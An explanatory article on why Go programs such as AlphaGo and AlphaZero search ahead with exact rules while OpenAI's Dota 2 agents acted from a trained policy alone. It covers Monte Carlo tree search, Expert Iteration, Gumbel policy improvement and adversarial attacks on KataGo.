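# Planning with a known or a learned forward model: why Go programs search ahead and OpenAI's Dota 2 agents did not

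## What a forward model is and what an agent can do with one

A forward model is a function that takes a situation and an action and returns the situation that follows. The rules of Go are a forward model because they determine the next board from the current board and a move. A program that contains the rules can therefore try out moves before committing to one. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did this during its games. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, used a trained neural network that took in the current situation and put out an action several times a second, without searching through possible continuations.

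The Go and Dota 2 systems both improved by playing against themselves, and both beat top human players. Only the Go system searched ahead, in large part because of how much search requires from a forward model.

### The basic terms, in a Go position and a Dota 2 moment

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, the program that acts, improves by trial and error. This section uses two example positions. In the Go position, Black is to move and can capture a white stone. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, while streams of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march at the enemy. A hero earns gold by landing the killing blow, or "last hit", on a creep. In the Dota 2 position, a hero with very little health left stands in front of a nearly dead creep, and the woods behind the creep are out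 of sight.

The *state* is everything that affects how the game can continue. In Go, that means the positions of the stones, the side to move and enough of the history to apply the rule against repeating a position. In Dota 2, it means the location, health and items of every unit on both teams, including any hidden in the woods.

An *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives. A Go player sees the whole state, but a Dota 2 team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings. The "fog of war" covers the rest, so the game has *hidden information*. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at each step. For an enemy hero in the fog, the values were those from the last step at which the hero was visible.

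An *action* in Go is either placing a stone on a point or passing. For OpenAI Five, an action was a command such as "move" or "attack", plus a target if the command needed one.

The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting, and the agent is trained to make the total as large as possible. Go programs such as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no reward before the game ends. Berner and colleagues gave their Dota 2 agents 5 for a win, but also rewarded smaller events during the game. The death of an agent's own hero brought −1, and a last hit brought about 0.4, including the reward for the gold and experience gained.

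A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Formally it is a function from what the agent has observed so far to a probability for each action. A *value function* estimates how much reward is still to come. In Go, with rewards of +1 and −1, a value of 0.2 amounts to a 60% chance of winning. The version that matters most here, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It obeys the Bellman equation:

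Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action the policy picks there, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The average is over the next states the game may produce and the actions the policy may pick. An agent with a forward model can compute the right-hand side for any action before taking it. An agent without one has to take the action, see what happens and correct its estimate of Q.

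If the agent had the exact Q for the best possible play, it would not need to look ahead, because it could take the action with the highest Q. Search helps because learned estimates of Q are rough.

In *self-play*, an agent trains by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%.

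### What a search needs from a forward model

A forward model is a function, s′ = f(s, a), if the environment is deterministic, and a probability distribution, p(s′, r | s, a), over next states and rewards if chance is involved. In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) distinguish forward models from backward models, which take a state and return the states and actions that could have led to it, and inverse models, which take two states and return the action that connects them. Forward models are by far the most common and are the kind used for looking ahead.

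When a Go program plays Black, the rules determine the board that follows each possible reply by White, but not which reply White will choose. The program's search therefore applies the rules to White's possible replies and usually assumes that White will pick the one that is best for White.

A forward model has to be accurate before an agent can search with it, because the search chooses between actions based on the model's predictions. Accuracy is harder to achieve when chance is involved. Suppose a creep turns left half of the time and right the other half. A model that returns the average outcome puts the creep in the middle, possibly inside a wall. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) warn in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* that an expected state may not be a valid state, and that feeding it back into the model for another step may produce nothing useful.

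The model also has to be fast to run, because a search calls it many times for a single decision. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations one path at a time and explores the promising ones more. A simulation is one pass from the current position to a new leaf and back. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) report in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that a search of 800 simulations on a Go position takes about 0.1 seconds.

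In training, OpenAI ran the Dota 2 engine at roughly half the speed of a live match. One copy of the game got through fewer than four of the agent's steps per second, so 800 steps would take about three and a half minutes, more than a thousand times as long as in Go. This comparison somewhat overstates Go's speed advantage, because OpenAI chose the slow pace to run more than twice as many games in parallel, and nothing suggests that it was the fastest the engine could go.

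A search must also be able to start the model from any chosen state. To compare two moves, a program has to apply one, return to the earlier position and apply the other. A Go program can do this easily by working on a copy of the position. With a running video game, the program needs a way to save and restore the whole match.

Finally, the agent needs to know the current state, since a model that predicts the next state from the current one is of limited use without it. A Go player can see the whole board, but a Dota 2 player often can't tell whether an enemy hero is standing in the woods. Hidden information makes search harder because the program must reason over many possible states at once. Search is still possible, and Schrittwieser and colleagues count poker among the games in which planning programs have beaten human champions.

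### Playing games for experience and branching for a decision

A simulator is a program that runs the real dynamics of a game. People often confuse two different ways of using one.

One use of a forward model is to produce experience for training. The simulator starts a game, the policy picks an action, and the simulator advances by a step. They repeat this until the game ends, and the simulator never has to return to an earlier point in the game. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make actions that turned out well more probable. The other use is *decision-time search*, in which the agent simulates several possible futures from its current situation before acting. It compares them, acts, and discards the simulated futures.

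Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) define the distinction precisely in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. An algorithm with *settable* access can query the dynamics at any state and action, in any order, whereas one with *resettable* access can only continue from its current state or start a new game. They reserve the word "model" for settable access. MCTS needs settable access, while Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values from experience, needs only resettable access.

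The kind of access also affects what an agent has to store. An agent that can branch from the present state can build a solution for that state alone and discard it after the move. Moerland and colleagues argue that an agent that can only move forward does best to store a solution for every state it might meet, because it cannot go back and try again from the same state. In practice, it stores these solutions in a large trained network.

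OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agents on experience from the real game engine, run on a large pool of machines, so the dynamics in training were those of the actual game. The interface that Berner and colleagues built around the engine could configure a game, advance it by one step and reset it, which is resettable access. But OpenAI Five never rewound a match in progress to try a different action, either in training or against human opponents.

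### What branching buys, in numbers

The hero with little health can attack the creep and collect the last hit, or it can step back. In this example, an enemy hero is close enough to kill it if it attacks, but not if it retreats. The rewards below are OpenAI's figures for a last hit and a death. For simplicity, the calculation omits discounting, lost health and the enemy's gain from the kill. Including the last two would only make the death worse.

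| Action | Immediate reward | Total if the enemy strikes | Total if the enemy holds off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the last hit | +0.4 | 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Step back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last hit gives the higher immediate reward, but a two-move search favors stepping back. The search saves the situation, applies the attack and records +0.4. It then applies each enemy reply in turn and keeps the one that is worst for the hero, which gives −0.6. Next it restores the saved situation and does the same for the retreat, which gives 0. Resettable access does not allow this restoring step, because once the hero is dead, the game can only continue from there or restart from the beginning.

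The worst-case assumption matters too. If the enemy strikes with probability p, the attack is worth 0.4 − p on average, so it is the right choice whenever p is below 0.4. The forward model provides the 0.4 and the −1 but not p, which depends on how the opponent plays and whether anyone is in the woods.

An agent without search can still learn to step back. If weakened heroes repeatedly die going for last hits in the training games, training makes that action less likely in similar situations. In effect, the agent has compared the two actions over thousands of earlier games. But it cannot work out the answer afresh for a situation unlike any it has trained on.

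### Model-free and model-based learning

*Model-free* learning produces a policy or value function from experience without using a forward model to plan. *Model-based* learning also uses a model. Schrittwieser and colleagues classify OpenAI Five as model-free, along with AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. The label can mislead, because OpenAI Five trained on an enormous amount of play in an exact simulator. It is model-free only because it used the simulator for playing games and not for planning.

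If nobody can write down the forward model, an agent may be able to learn it. The simplest *learned model* is a table of counts. If action a in state s has led to state s₁ seven times and to s₂ three times, the model predicts s₁ with probability 0.7. The table grows very quickly as states gain more features, as Moerland and colleagues note in their survey, so for problems like video games researchers train a neural network to make the prediction. Often the network predicts a *latent state*, a vector of numbers that represents the situation but need not reproduce everything on the screen.

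Many researchers call a learned model of this kind a *world model*, but they use the term loosely. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, complains that it now covers both explicit models that an agent can run forward step by step and predictive regularities inside a network that has no separate model to run. Here it means only the explicit kind. When a network does something like lookahead within its own activations, that is a separate case, called *internal lookahead*.

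A learned model can do either of the simulator's jobs described above. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches with its learned model before it acts. Dreamer, an agent developed mainly for video games and control tasks, generates imagined experience with its model, trains a policy on that experience, and then acts directly from the policy. The idea behind Dreamer goes back to Dyna, a 1990 design that used new experience to improve both a model and the agent's predictions, then used the model to improve the predictions further. Moerland and colleagues classify systems by what they learn, which would put MuZero and Dreamer in the same category. Classifying systems by when they use the model separates the two and gives four designs.

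| Design | Forward model | Used in training? | Used to search before acting? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known model with search | The written rules | Yes | Yes | AlphaZero |
| Learned model with search | A trained network | Yes | Yes | MuZero |
| Learned model used only in training | A trained network | Yes | No | Dreamer |
| No model | None | No | No | OpenAI Five |

The boundary of the bottom row is slightly unclear, because many model-free agents store past steps and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. If the agent has already taken an action in a given state, it can look up the next state and the reward in the store, and a forward model would return the same information. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in such cases replay may be impossible to distinguish from an accurate deterministic model. For an action the agent has never tried in that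 state, the store has no entry, but a model still produces a prediction, which may be wrong.

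## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero search ahead with exact rules

The rules of Go give a program everything a search needs from a forward model, but the game has too many continuations to examine them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), who introduced AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, estimate that a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and that a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. Trying every move with every reply leads to about 62,500 positions, while AlphaGo Zero, the program's 2017 successor, ran only 1,600 simulations for each move of its training games.

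A search can save effort by stopping partway down a line of play to estimate who is winning, and by skipping moves that look bad. DeepMind trained neural networks for both tasks and used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to decide which lines to follow.

### One simulation from start to finish

AlphaGo Zero's search is simpler than the original AlphaGo's and easier to follow. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes it. The program builds a tree whose nodes are board positions and whose branches are moves. The root is the current position in the game. For each branch, the program stores the number of simulations that followed it, the average value they found, and the probability the network assigned to the move. A simulation has four steps.

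In *selection*, the program walks down the tree from the root. At each position it uses a formula to choose a move, favoring moves with good results so far and moves to which the network gave a high probability. It then uses the rules of the game to compute the next board. On White's turns the program applies the same formula to White's results, so it mostly explores the replies that look best for White. The walk ends at a leaf, a position that the program has not evaluated before.

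In *expansion*, the program adds the leaf's possible moves to the tree. The rules determine which moves are legal, and the network assigns each one a probability. The network's input includes the last eight boards because the rules forbid repeating a position. AlphaGo Zero considers every legal move, even one that fills a player's own "eyes", the enclosed points that keep a group of stones alive. Earlier programs used hand-written rules to exclude such moves.

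In *evaluation*, the network estimates the game's outcome from the leaf as a number between −1 and +1 for the player to move. The same run of the network also produces the move probabilities. If the game is already over at the leaf, the program uses the rules to determine the winner instead. A game ends when both players pass, or after 722 moves. AlphaGo Zero scores these endings by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of the Go rules for computers, because human scoring is not well defined when the players stop before settling the borders of their territory.

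In *backup*, the program follows the path back to the root. For each move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and includes the new value in the average. The value changes sign at every step because a position that is good for White is equally bad for Black.

After the search, the program plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues chose this for AlphaGo because the visit count is less sensitive to outliers than the average value, which may be high by luck for a move with only two visits. The program then keeps the part of the tree below that move and discards the rest. It can reuse this part because the rules are exact. If the tree contains the opponent's reply, the resulting board is identical to the one in the tree, so the numbers stored below it are still valid.

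### The selection rule with numbers

At a position s, the program picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value, for the player to move, of the simulations that have taken move a from position s. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, and N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken it. The sum over all legal moves b is the total number of visits to moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, an exploration bonus that is large for a move with a high probability and few visits and shrinks as those visits accumulate.

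Suppose that c is 1 and that Black has three moves to consider after 15 simulations.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.6 · √15 / 11 = 0.211 | 0.711 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 · √15 / 6 = 0.194 | 0.744 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 · √15 / 1 = 0.387 | 0.387 |

B has the highest score, so the next simulation goes through B. Suppose it reaches a leaf worth 0.2 to Black. B now has six visits, and its average falls to (5 · 0.55 + 0.2) / 6 = 0.492. With 16 visits in total, A scores 0.718, B 0.663 and C 0.400, so the following simulation goes through A.

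Before that update, A had the most visits but B had the highest average. AlphaGo extended its search when the most-visited move did not also have the highest average. In the example, one more simulation gives A both, for now.

C still has no visits, but its bonus grows with the square root of the total number of visits. If the averages of A and B stayed where they are, C would get its first visit after about 40 simulations. A larger c would make that visit happen sooner. AlphaGo used c = 5, and with that value the program would have tried C immediately, because C would have scored 1.94 against 1.56 for A and 1.52 for B.

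MCTS averages the values below a move, while the strongest chess programs of the time used *minimax*, which gives a move the value it has if both sides play their best from then on. If the leaf worth 0.2 had been the result of White's best reply, minimax would have lowered B to 0.2. In the AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) give a reason to prefer the average when the values come from a neural network: errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions, whereas minimax selects extreme values and so carries the largest errors up to the root.

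But the average is slow to reflect a refutation. If White has a single reply that refutes B, the first simulation to find it lowers B's average only a little, and the search must return to that reply many times before it dominates the average. With enough simulations it does, and in theory the search converges on perfect play, but no Go program comes close to that limit.

### AlphaGo's networks and fast playouts

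The 2016 program had one network for choosing moves, called the policy network, and another for judging positions. Silver and colleagues trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. It had 13 layers and chose the same move as the human player 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it by self-play, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

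AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, which had learned from human games, than with the copy trained further by self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player. A search needs several candidate moves to compare. The researchers thought the original worked better because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best move. The value network, which judges positions, did better when it had learned from games that the stronger copy played.

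AlphaGo also had a third source of information, which was much cruder. From each leaf, a very fast policy played both sides until the end of the game, and the rules determined the winner. This is a *playout*, and the randomness of playouts is what gives Monte Carlo tree search its name. The fast policy matched human moves only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, against 3 milliseconds for the policy network. AlphaGo combined the two estimates of a leaf:

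V = (1 − λ) · v + λ · z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of the playout (+1 or −1), and λ was 0.5, so v and z counted equally. The value network estimates how the game would end under strong play, while the playout gives the exact result of a game between two weak players.

The researchers measured what each part added by entering versions of AlphaGo with parts removed in a tournament, with five seconds per move on one machine. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games.

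| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with the value network, no playouts | 2,177 |
| Search with playouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Search with both | 2,890 |

The full program running on one machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015.

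In its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had in its match against the world champion Garry Kasparov. AlphaGo relied on its neural networks for much of what Deep Blue had done by searching. But it still used the exact rules of Go to generate every position it examined, whether in the tree or in a playout.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

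AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the playouts and the hand-designed descriptions of the board. It replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs and received only the stones, their recent history and the color to play. The original AlphaGo generally added a position to its search tree only after about 40 visits, while AlphaGo Zero added every leaf that it evaluated.

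After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on 4 TPUs, Google's specialized processors, while its opponent used 48. A large part of the improvement came from the network's design. Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games and tested each with the same search. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

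AlphaZero, which also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, removed several features that suited only Go. A Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, and AlphaGo Zero did this at random before each evaluation to average out the network's biases for particular orientations. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, and AlphaZero did not transform the board in any of the three games. It also estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws.

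In Go, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls this result interesting because AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo Zero, did not use the symmetries of the Go board. DeepMind had also trained a stronger version of AlphaGo Zero, with a larger network, for 40 days.

All three programs were given the rules of the game. Silver and colleagues list "perfect knowledge of the game rules" among the few things they gave AlphaZero. The search used the rules to work out the position after a sequence of moves, to recognize the end of a game and to score it. For a new game, the programmers had to code its rules, write new input and output formats for the network and train again, but they kept the same search algorithm.

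### Strength with and without search

The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days provides the cleanest measurement of what search adds in Go. Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament both as the full program, with five seconds per move, and as the network alone, which played the move with the highest probability without searching. The full program was rated 5,185 and the network alone 3,055.

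The Elo formula translates a gap of 2,130 points into about one win in 200,000 games for the network. Those exact odds are unreliable, because nobody played anything like that many games and the ratings depend on results against opponents of intermediate strength. But the direction and rough size of the effect are not in doubt. Search raised the program from well below the 3,739 rating of the earlier version that beat Lee Sedol to far above it.

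The network alone was still a strong player, rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors. The comparison also slightly understates the network's strength, because the network-only player didn't use its own value estimates. Using them to choose a move would have meant applying the rules to each legal move and evaluating the resulting boards, which is already a search one move deep.

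In the 2016 paper's tests, AlphaGo grew stronger with more hardware at a fixed two seconds per move. More hardware allows more simulations in the same time, so it has roughly the same effect as thinking longer. With one search thread, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,203. Each doubling of the threads, up to 32, added between 89 and 190 points, and later doublings generally added less. The largest system, with 280 graphics processors, reached 3,168, only 28 points more than a system with 176.

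The AlphaZero team varied thinking time only in chess and shogi. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than its opponents did, although it examined far fewer positions. In chess it searched about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, ran AlphaZero-style programs on several games and also found that more simulations improved play but made each decision take longer. One of the games was Go on a small 9×9 board with a clock, where each simulation used one unit of the player's time. Their best results came from adding a small network that decided at each move how long to search, which outperformed every fixed amount of search. The clock matters much less in ordinary Go than in a video game, because the board stays the same while a player thinks.

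### Why exact rules allow deep lines

Suppose AlphaGo Zero follows a line for twenty moves. Every move is legal, and the final board is exactly the one those moves would produce in a real game. The only possible error is in the value the network assigns to that board. If the forward model instead had an independent 1% chance of getting each new board wrong, it would have the right board after twenty moves only 82% of the time.

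The opponent may still depart from the expected sequence of moves, since the search only assumes that the opponent plays similarly to the program. An unexpected move may make most of the search tree useless, but the program can then search again from the new position, where its rules are just as accurate.

Ladders show why search depth matters. A *ladder* is a chase in which one player threatens to capture a group on every move and the other keeps extending the group to escape. It may run diagonally across the whole board, and a single stone on the far side can decide the result. Human beginners learn to read ladders early because each move is nearly forced. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training, much later than Silver and colleagues had expected.

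A program with exact rules can play out the chase in a ladder. The original AlphaGo did this before passing the position to its network. A small dedicated search worked out whether each move would capture a group in a ladder or let it escape, and the result became part of the network's input. In effect, the programmers used the rules to compute a fact that the network would otherwise have had to estimate.

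### Where the evaluation fails: the attacks on KataGo

The value at the end of a line is a learned estimate, and researchers have found positions where it is badly wrong. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which combines a neural network with MCTS as AlphaZero does. Without search, the KataGo of 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly the same as a simulation), it was much stronger than any human.

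The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play only against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary also used MCTS, but at KataGo's turns in the tree it predicted the likely move with KataGo's own network, rather than assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. It therefore had an exact model of the game and a good model of its opponent.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the Tromp-Taylor rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that used more compute to simulate KataGo's search in full still won 88%. The mistake is only two passes from the end of the game, so a search can reach the end and compute the score directly from the rules.

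Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary that exploited a different weakness. This adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

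The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific flaw. Human experts have learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs. The problem also extends beyond KataGo. In separate work that Wang and colleagues discuss, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games when the replica used 800 visits.

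More search helped KataGo, but slowly. Against the version without the passing rule, the cyclic adversary won about 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used 10 million, more than 2,000 times as many.

Capturing the ring is an ordinary legal move, and the rules produce the right board after it. A search that followed the right line far enough would reach the loss. But the network probably misevaluates the ring in almost every position along the way, so its evaluations do little to direct more visits to that line. Averaging these evaluations does not help much either, because errors cancel only if they differ from one position to the next.

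KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with cyclic groups. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each. The table compares their main results for KataGo with the earlier ones.

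| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | Cyclic | No search | 100% |
| 2022, with the passing rule | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, retrained | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, retrained | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, retrained further | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
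| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% |

The smallest search in these tests of the defended versions was 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman. The defenses made the attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched a lot. But the adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the version of KataGo it attacked.

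In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. The attack is odd because KataGo's search already applies this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. KataGo still made this mistake in game after game at 512 visits. Higher visit counts weakened this attack much more than they weakened the cyclic attacks.

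For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They suspected that the convolutional design might be why KataGo misjudged large rings. The new program reached professional level, but cyclic attacks beat it too. The researchers now consider self-play training a likely cause, since a program that plays only against opponents with its own blind spots is unlikely to discover them.

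## How search produces the training targets in Go

The exact rules of Go also help a program during training. A search from a position usually finds a better distribution over moves than the network gives on its own, so the training algorithm can use the search result as a training target and adjust the network toward it. The next search starts from a better network and usually finds an even better distribution. AlphaZero began this loop with random weights.

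### One position through the loop

Suppose Black is to move in a self-play game and only three moves, A, B and C, matter. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A search of 100 simulations visits A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. Dividing these counts by 100 gives the target π = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The program draws its move at random with these probabilities, stores the position with its target and continues the game. When the game ends, the rules determine who won, and the program labels each stored position with z = +1 if the player to move there won or z = −1 if that player lost.

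In training, the network receives the stored position and puts out move probabilities p and a value v. Silver and colleagues adjust its weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c · ||θ||²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. When v is 0.2, the term is 0.64 if Black won and 1.44 if Black lost.

The term −π · log p is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the network's probabilities match the search's. It is the sum, over all moves, of each move's target times the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, with the sign reversed. Here it is 1.02, and its minimum is 0.90, when p equals π.

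The last term, c · ||θ||², is the sum of the squared weights times a small constant. It keeps the weights from growing large, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its training positions.

A training step moves p slightly toward π, which makes A and B more probable and C less probable. The next search from a similar position uses fewer simulations on C and can look further ahead after A and B.

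AlphaZero played 21 million training games of Go, running a search of 800 simulations for each move. At 150 moves per game, that makes about 3 billion searches. Most of the hardware ran these searches, with 5,000 TPUs generating games and 64 TPUs of a newer type training the network.

The loop can get stuck if the network gives a good move a probability near zero, because the search may never visit the move and the target will then be zero. AlphaZero therefore added random noise to the probabilities at the root of each training search. As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it beat the best earlier one in 55% of test games. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually.

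### Visit counts and game results as training signals

Each training target in Go has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing, which compare the moves available in a single position. A game result is one number for about 150 moves, so a blunder in a won game counts as a success.

An algorithm that learns only from game results has to average over many games to find out which moves mattered. Suppose one move leads to a win 52% of the time and another 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 5,000 games with each move. Most Go positions never occur twice, so the algorithm also has to pool results from similar positions. A search compares the two moves directly, in the position where the program has to choose between them.

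The search still depends on game results, because the network learned its values from them. What it adds comes from the exact rules.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured one part of the benefit. They trained two networks on 100,000 positions from a plain MCTS program with no neural network. One network learned only which move the search chose, and the other learned the share of visits each move received. Their error rates in predicting the search's choice were similar, at 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. Training on visit shares penalizes a mix-up between two nearly equal moves only lightly, so the network can trade accuracy on unimportant choices for accuracy on important ones.

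### Expert Iteration on Hex

Anthony and colleagues named the loop *Expert Iteration*. They developed it independently of DeepMind and published a first version after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper appeared. In their terms, the search is an expert that works out strong moves for one position at a time, and the network is an apprentice that learns to generalize them to other positions. The improved network then guides the search.

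They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, in this case 9×9. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides.

In their experiments, the apprentice learned from the search and then improved it. After training on more data, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the plain search it had learned from, although the search used 10,000 simulations per move and the apprentice used none. Search guided by the apprentice won 97% of games against the plain search, whereas plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

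The researchers also compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that learns from game results without search. Both methods started from the same network, and training time was measured by the number of network evaluations, including those made during search. Expert Iteration still learned faster and reached a higher level of play, with little variation over five runs. The researchers credit the search, which considers several replies to each move and so keeps the network from adapting too closely to its current opponent.

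A longer run added a value network. Late in this run, the apprentices without search comfortably outplayed the experts from earlier in training, so the network had learned much of what the searches found. The final program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former Hex champion program, when both used 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. The researchers could not obtain a newer version of MoHex that was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board.

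### When search is sure to improve the policy

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement operator as a procedure that turns any suboptimal policy into one that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. A procedure meets this definition if it shifts probability toward moves with higher Q, where Q is the exact value of each move under the old policy. The definition assumes a fixed environment. In self-play the opponent changes too, so a policy that improves against its current opponent may get worse against others.

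AlphaZero's visit counts can break the guarantee even when Q is exact. Suppose the network gives moves A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only D wins. With two simulations, the search visits A and then B, and the target becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A network that learns this target never plays D, so its chance of winning falls from 10% to zero. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) identified this failure, which can occur when the search leaves some moves at the root unvisited. With 800 simulations and 362 moves, AlphaZero probably left many Go moves unvisited, but most of them were moves to which the network had rightly given low probabilities.

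Their correction changes how the program picks moves to search. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero-style programs, sets out the steps. The program draws a random number g(a) for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's probability. Choosing the move with the largest sum is equivalent to drawing one move from the network's policy. Choosing the k largest gives k different candidates. The program searches only these and plays the one with the highest

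g(a) + log P(a) + σ(Q(a))

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move and σ is a function that increases with Q. On any given draw, the network alone would have played the candidate with the largest g + log P. Another candidate can overtake it only by having a higher Q. The program's move is therefore never worse than the network's, as long as the Q values are right.

In the example, a draw of two candidates includes D about 23% of the time. If σ gives Q enough weight, the program plays D whenever D is drawn, and its chance of winning rises from 10% to about 23%.

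The program divides its simulations among the candidates by *sequential halving*. It searches every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, searches the rest for longer and repeats. A chemical engineering paper, *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), gives a schedule for 200 simulations. Sixteen candidates get 3 simulations each, the best eight get 6 more each, the best four get another 12 each, and the last two get another 28 each.

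Visit counts would make a poor target here because the schedule largely fixes them. The Gumbel version instead multiplies each of the network's probabilities by exp(Q/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. η sets the size of the change. For moves it did not search, the program uses an estimate of the position's value as Q. In the example, Q is the chance of winning, the position's value is 0.1 and η is 0.5.

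| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before training | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Visit counts, A and B searched | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Gumbel target, A and B searched | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Gumbel target, B and D searched | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.42 |

When the search misses D, the Gumbel target leaves D's probability almost unchanged, so a later search can still find it. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* reports that the new method matched the best existing results on Go, chess and Atari video games, and did much better than earlier methods with few simulations.

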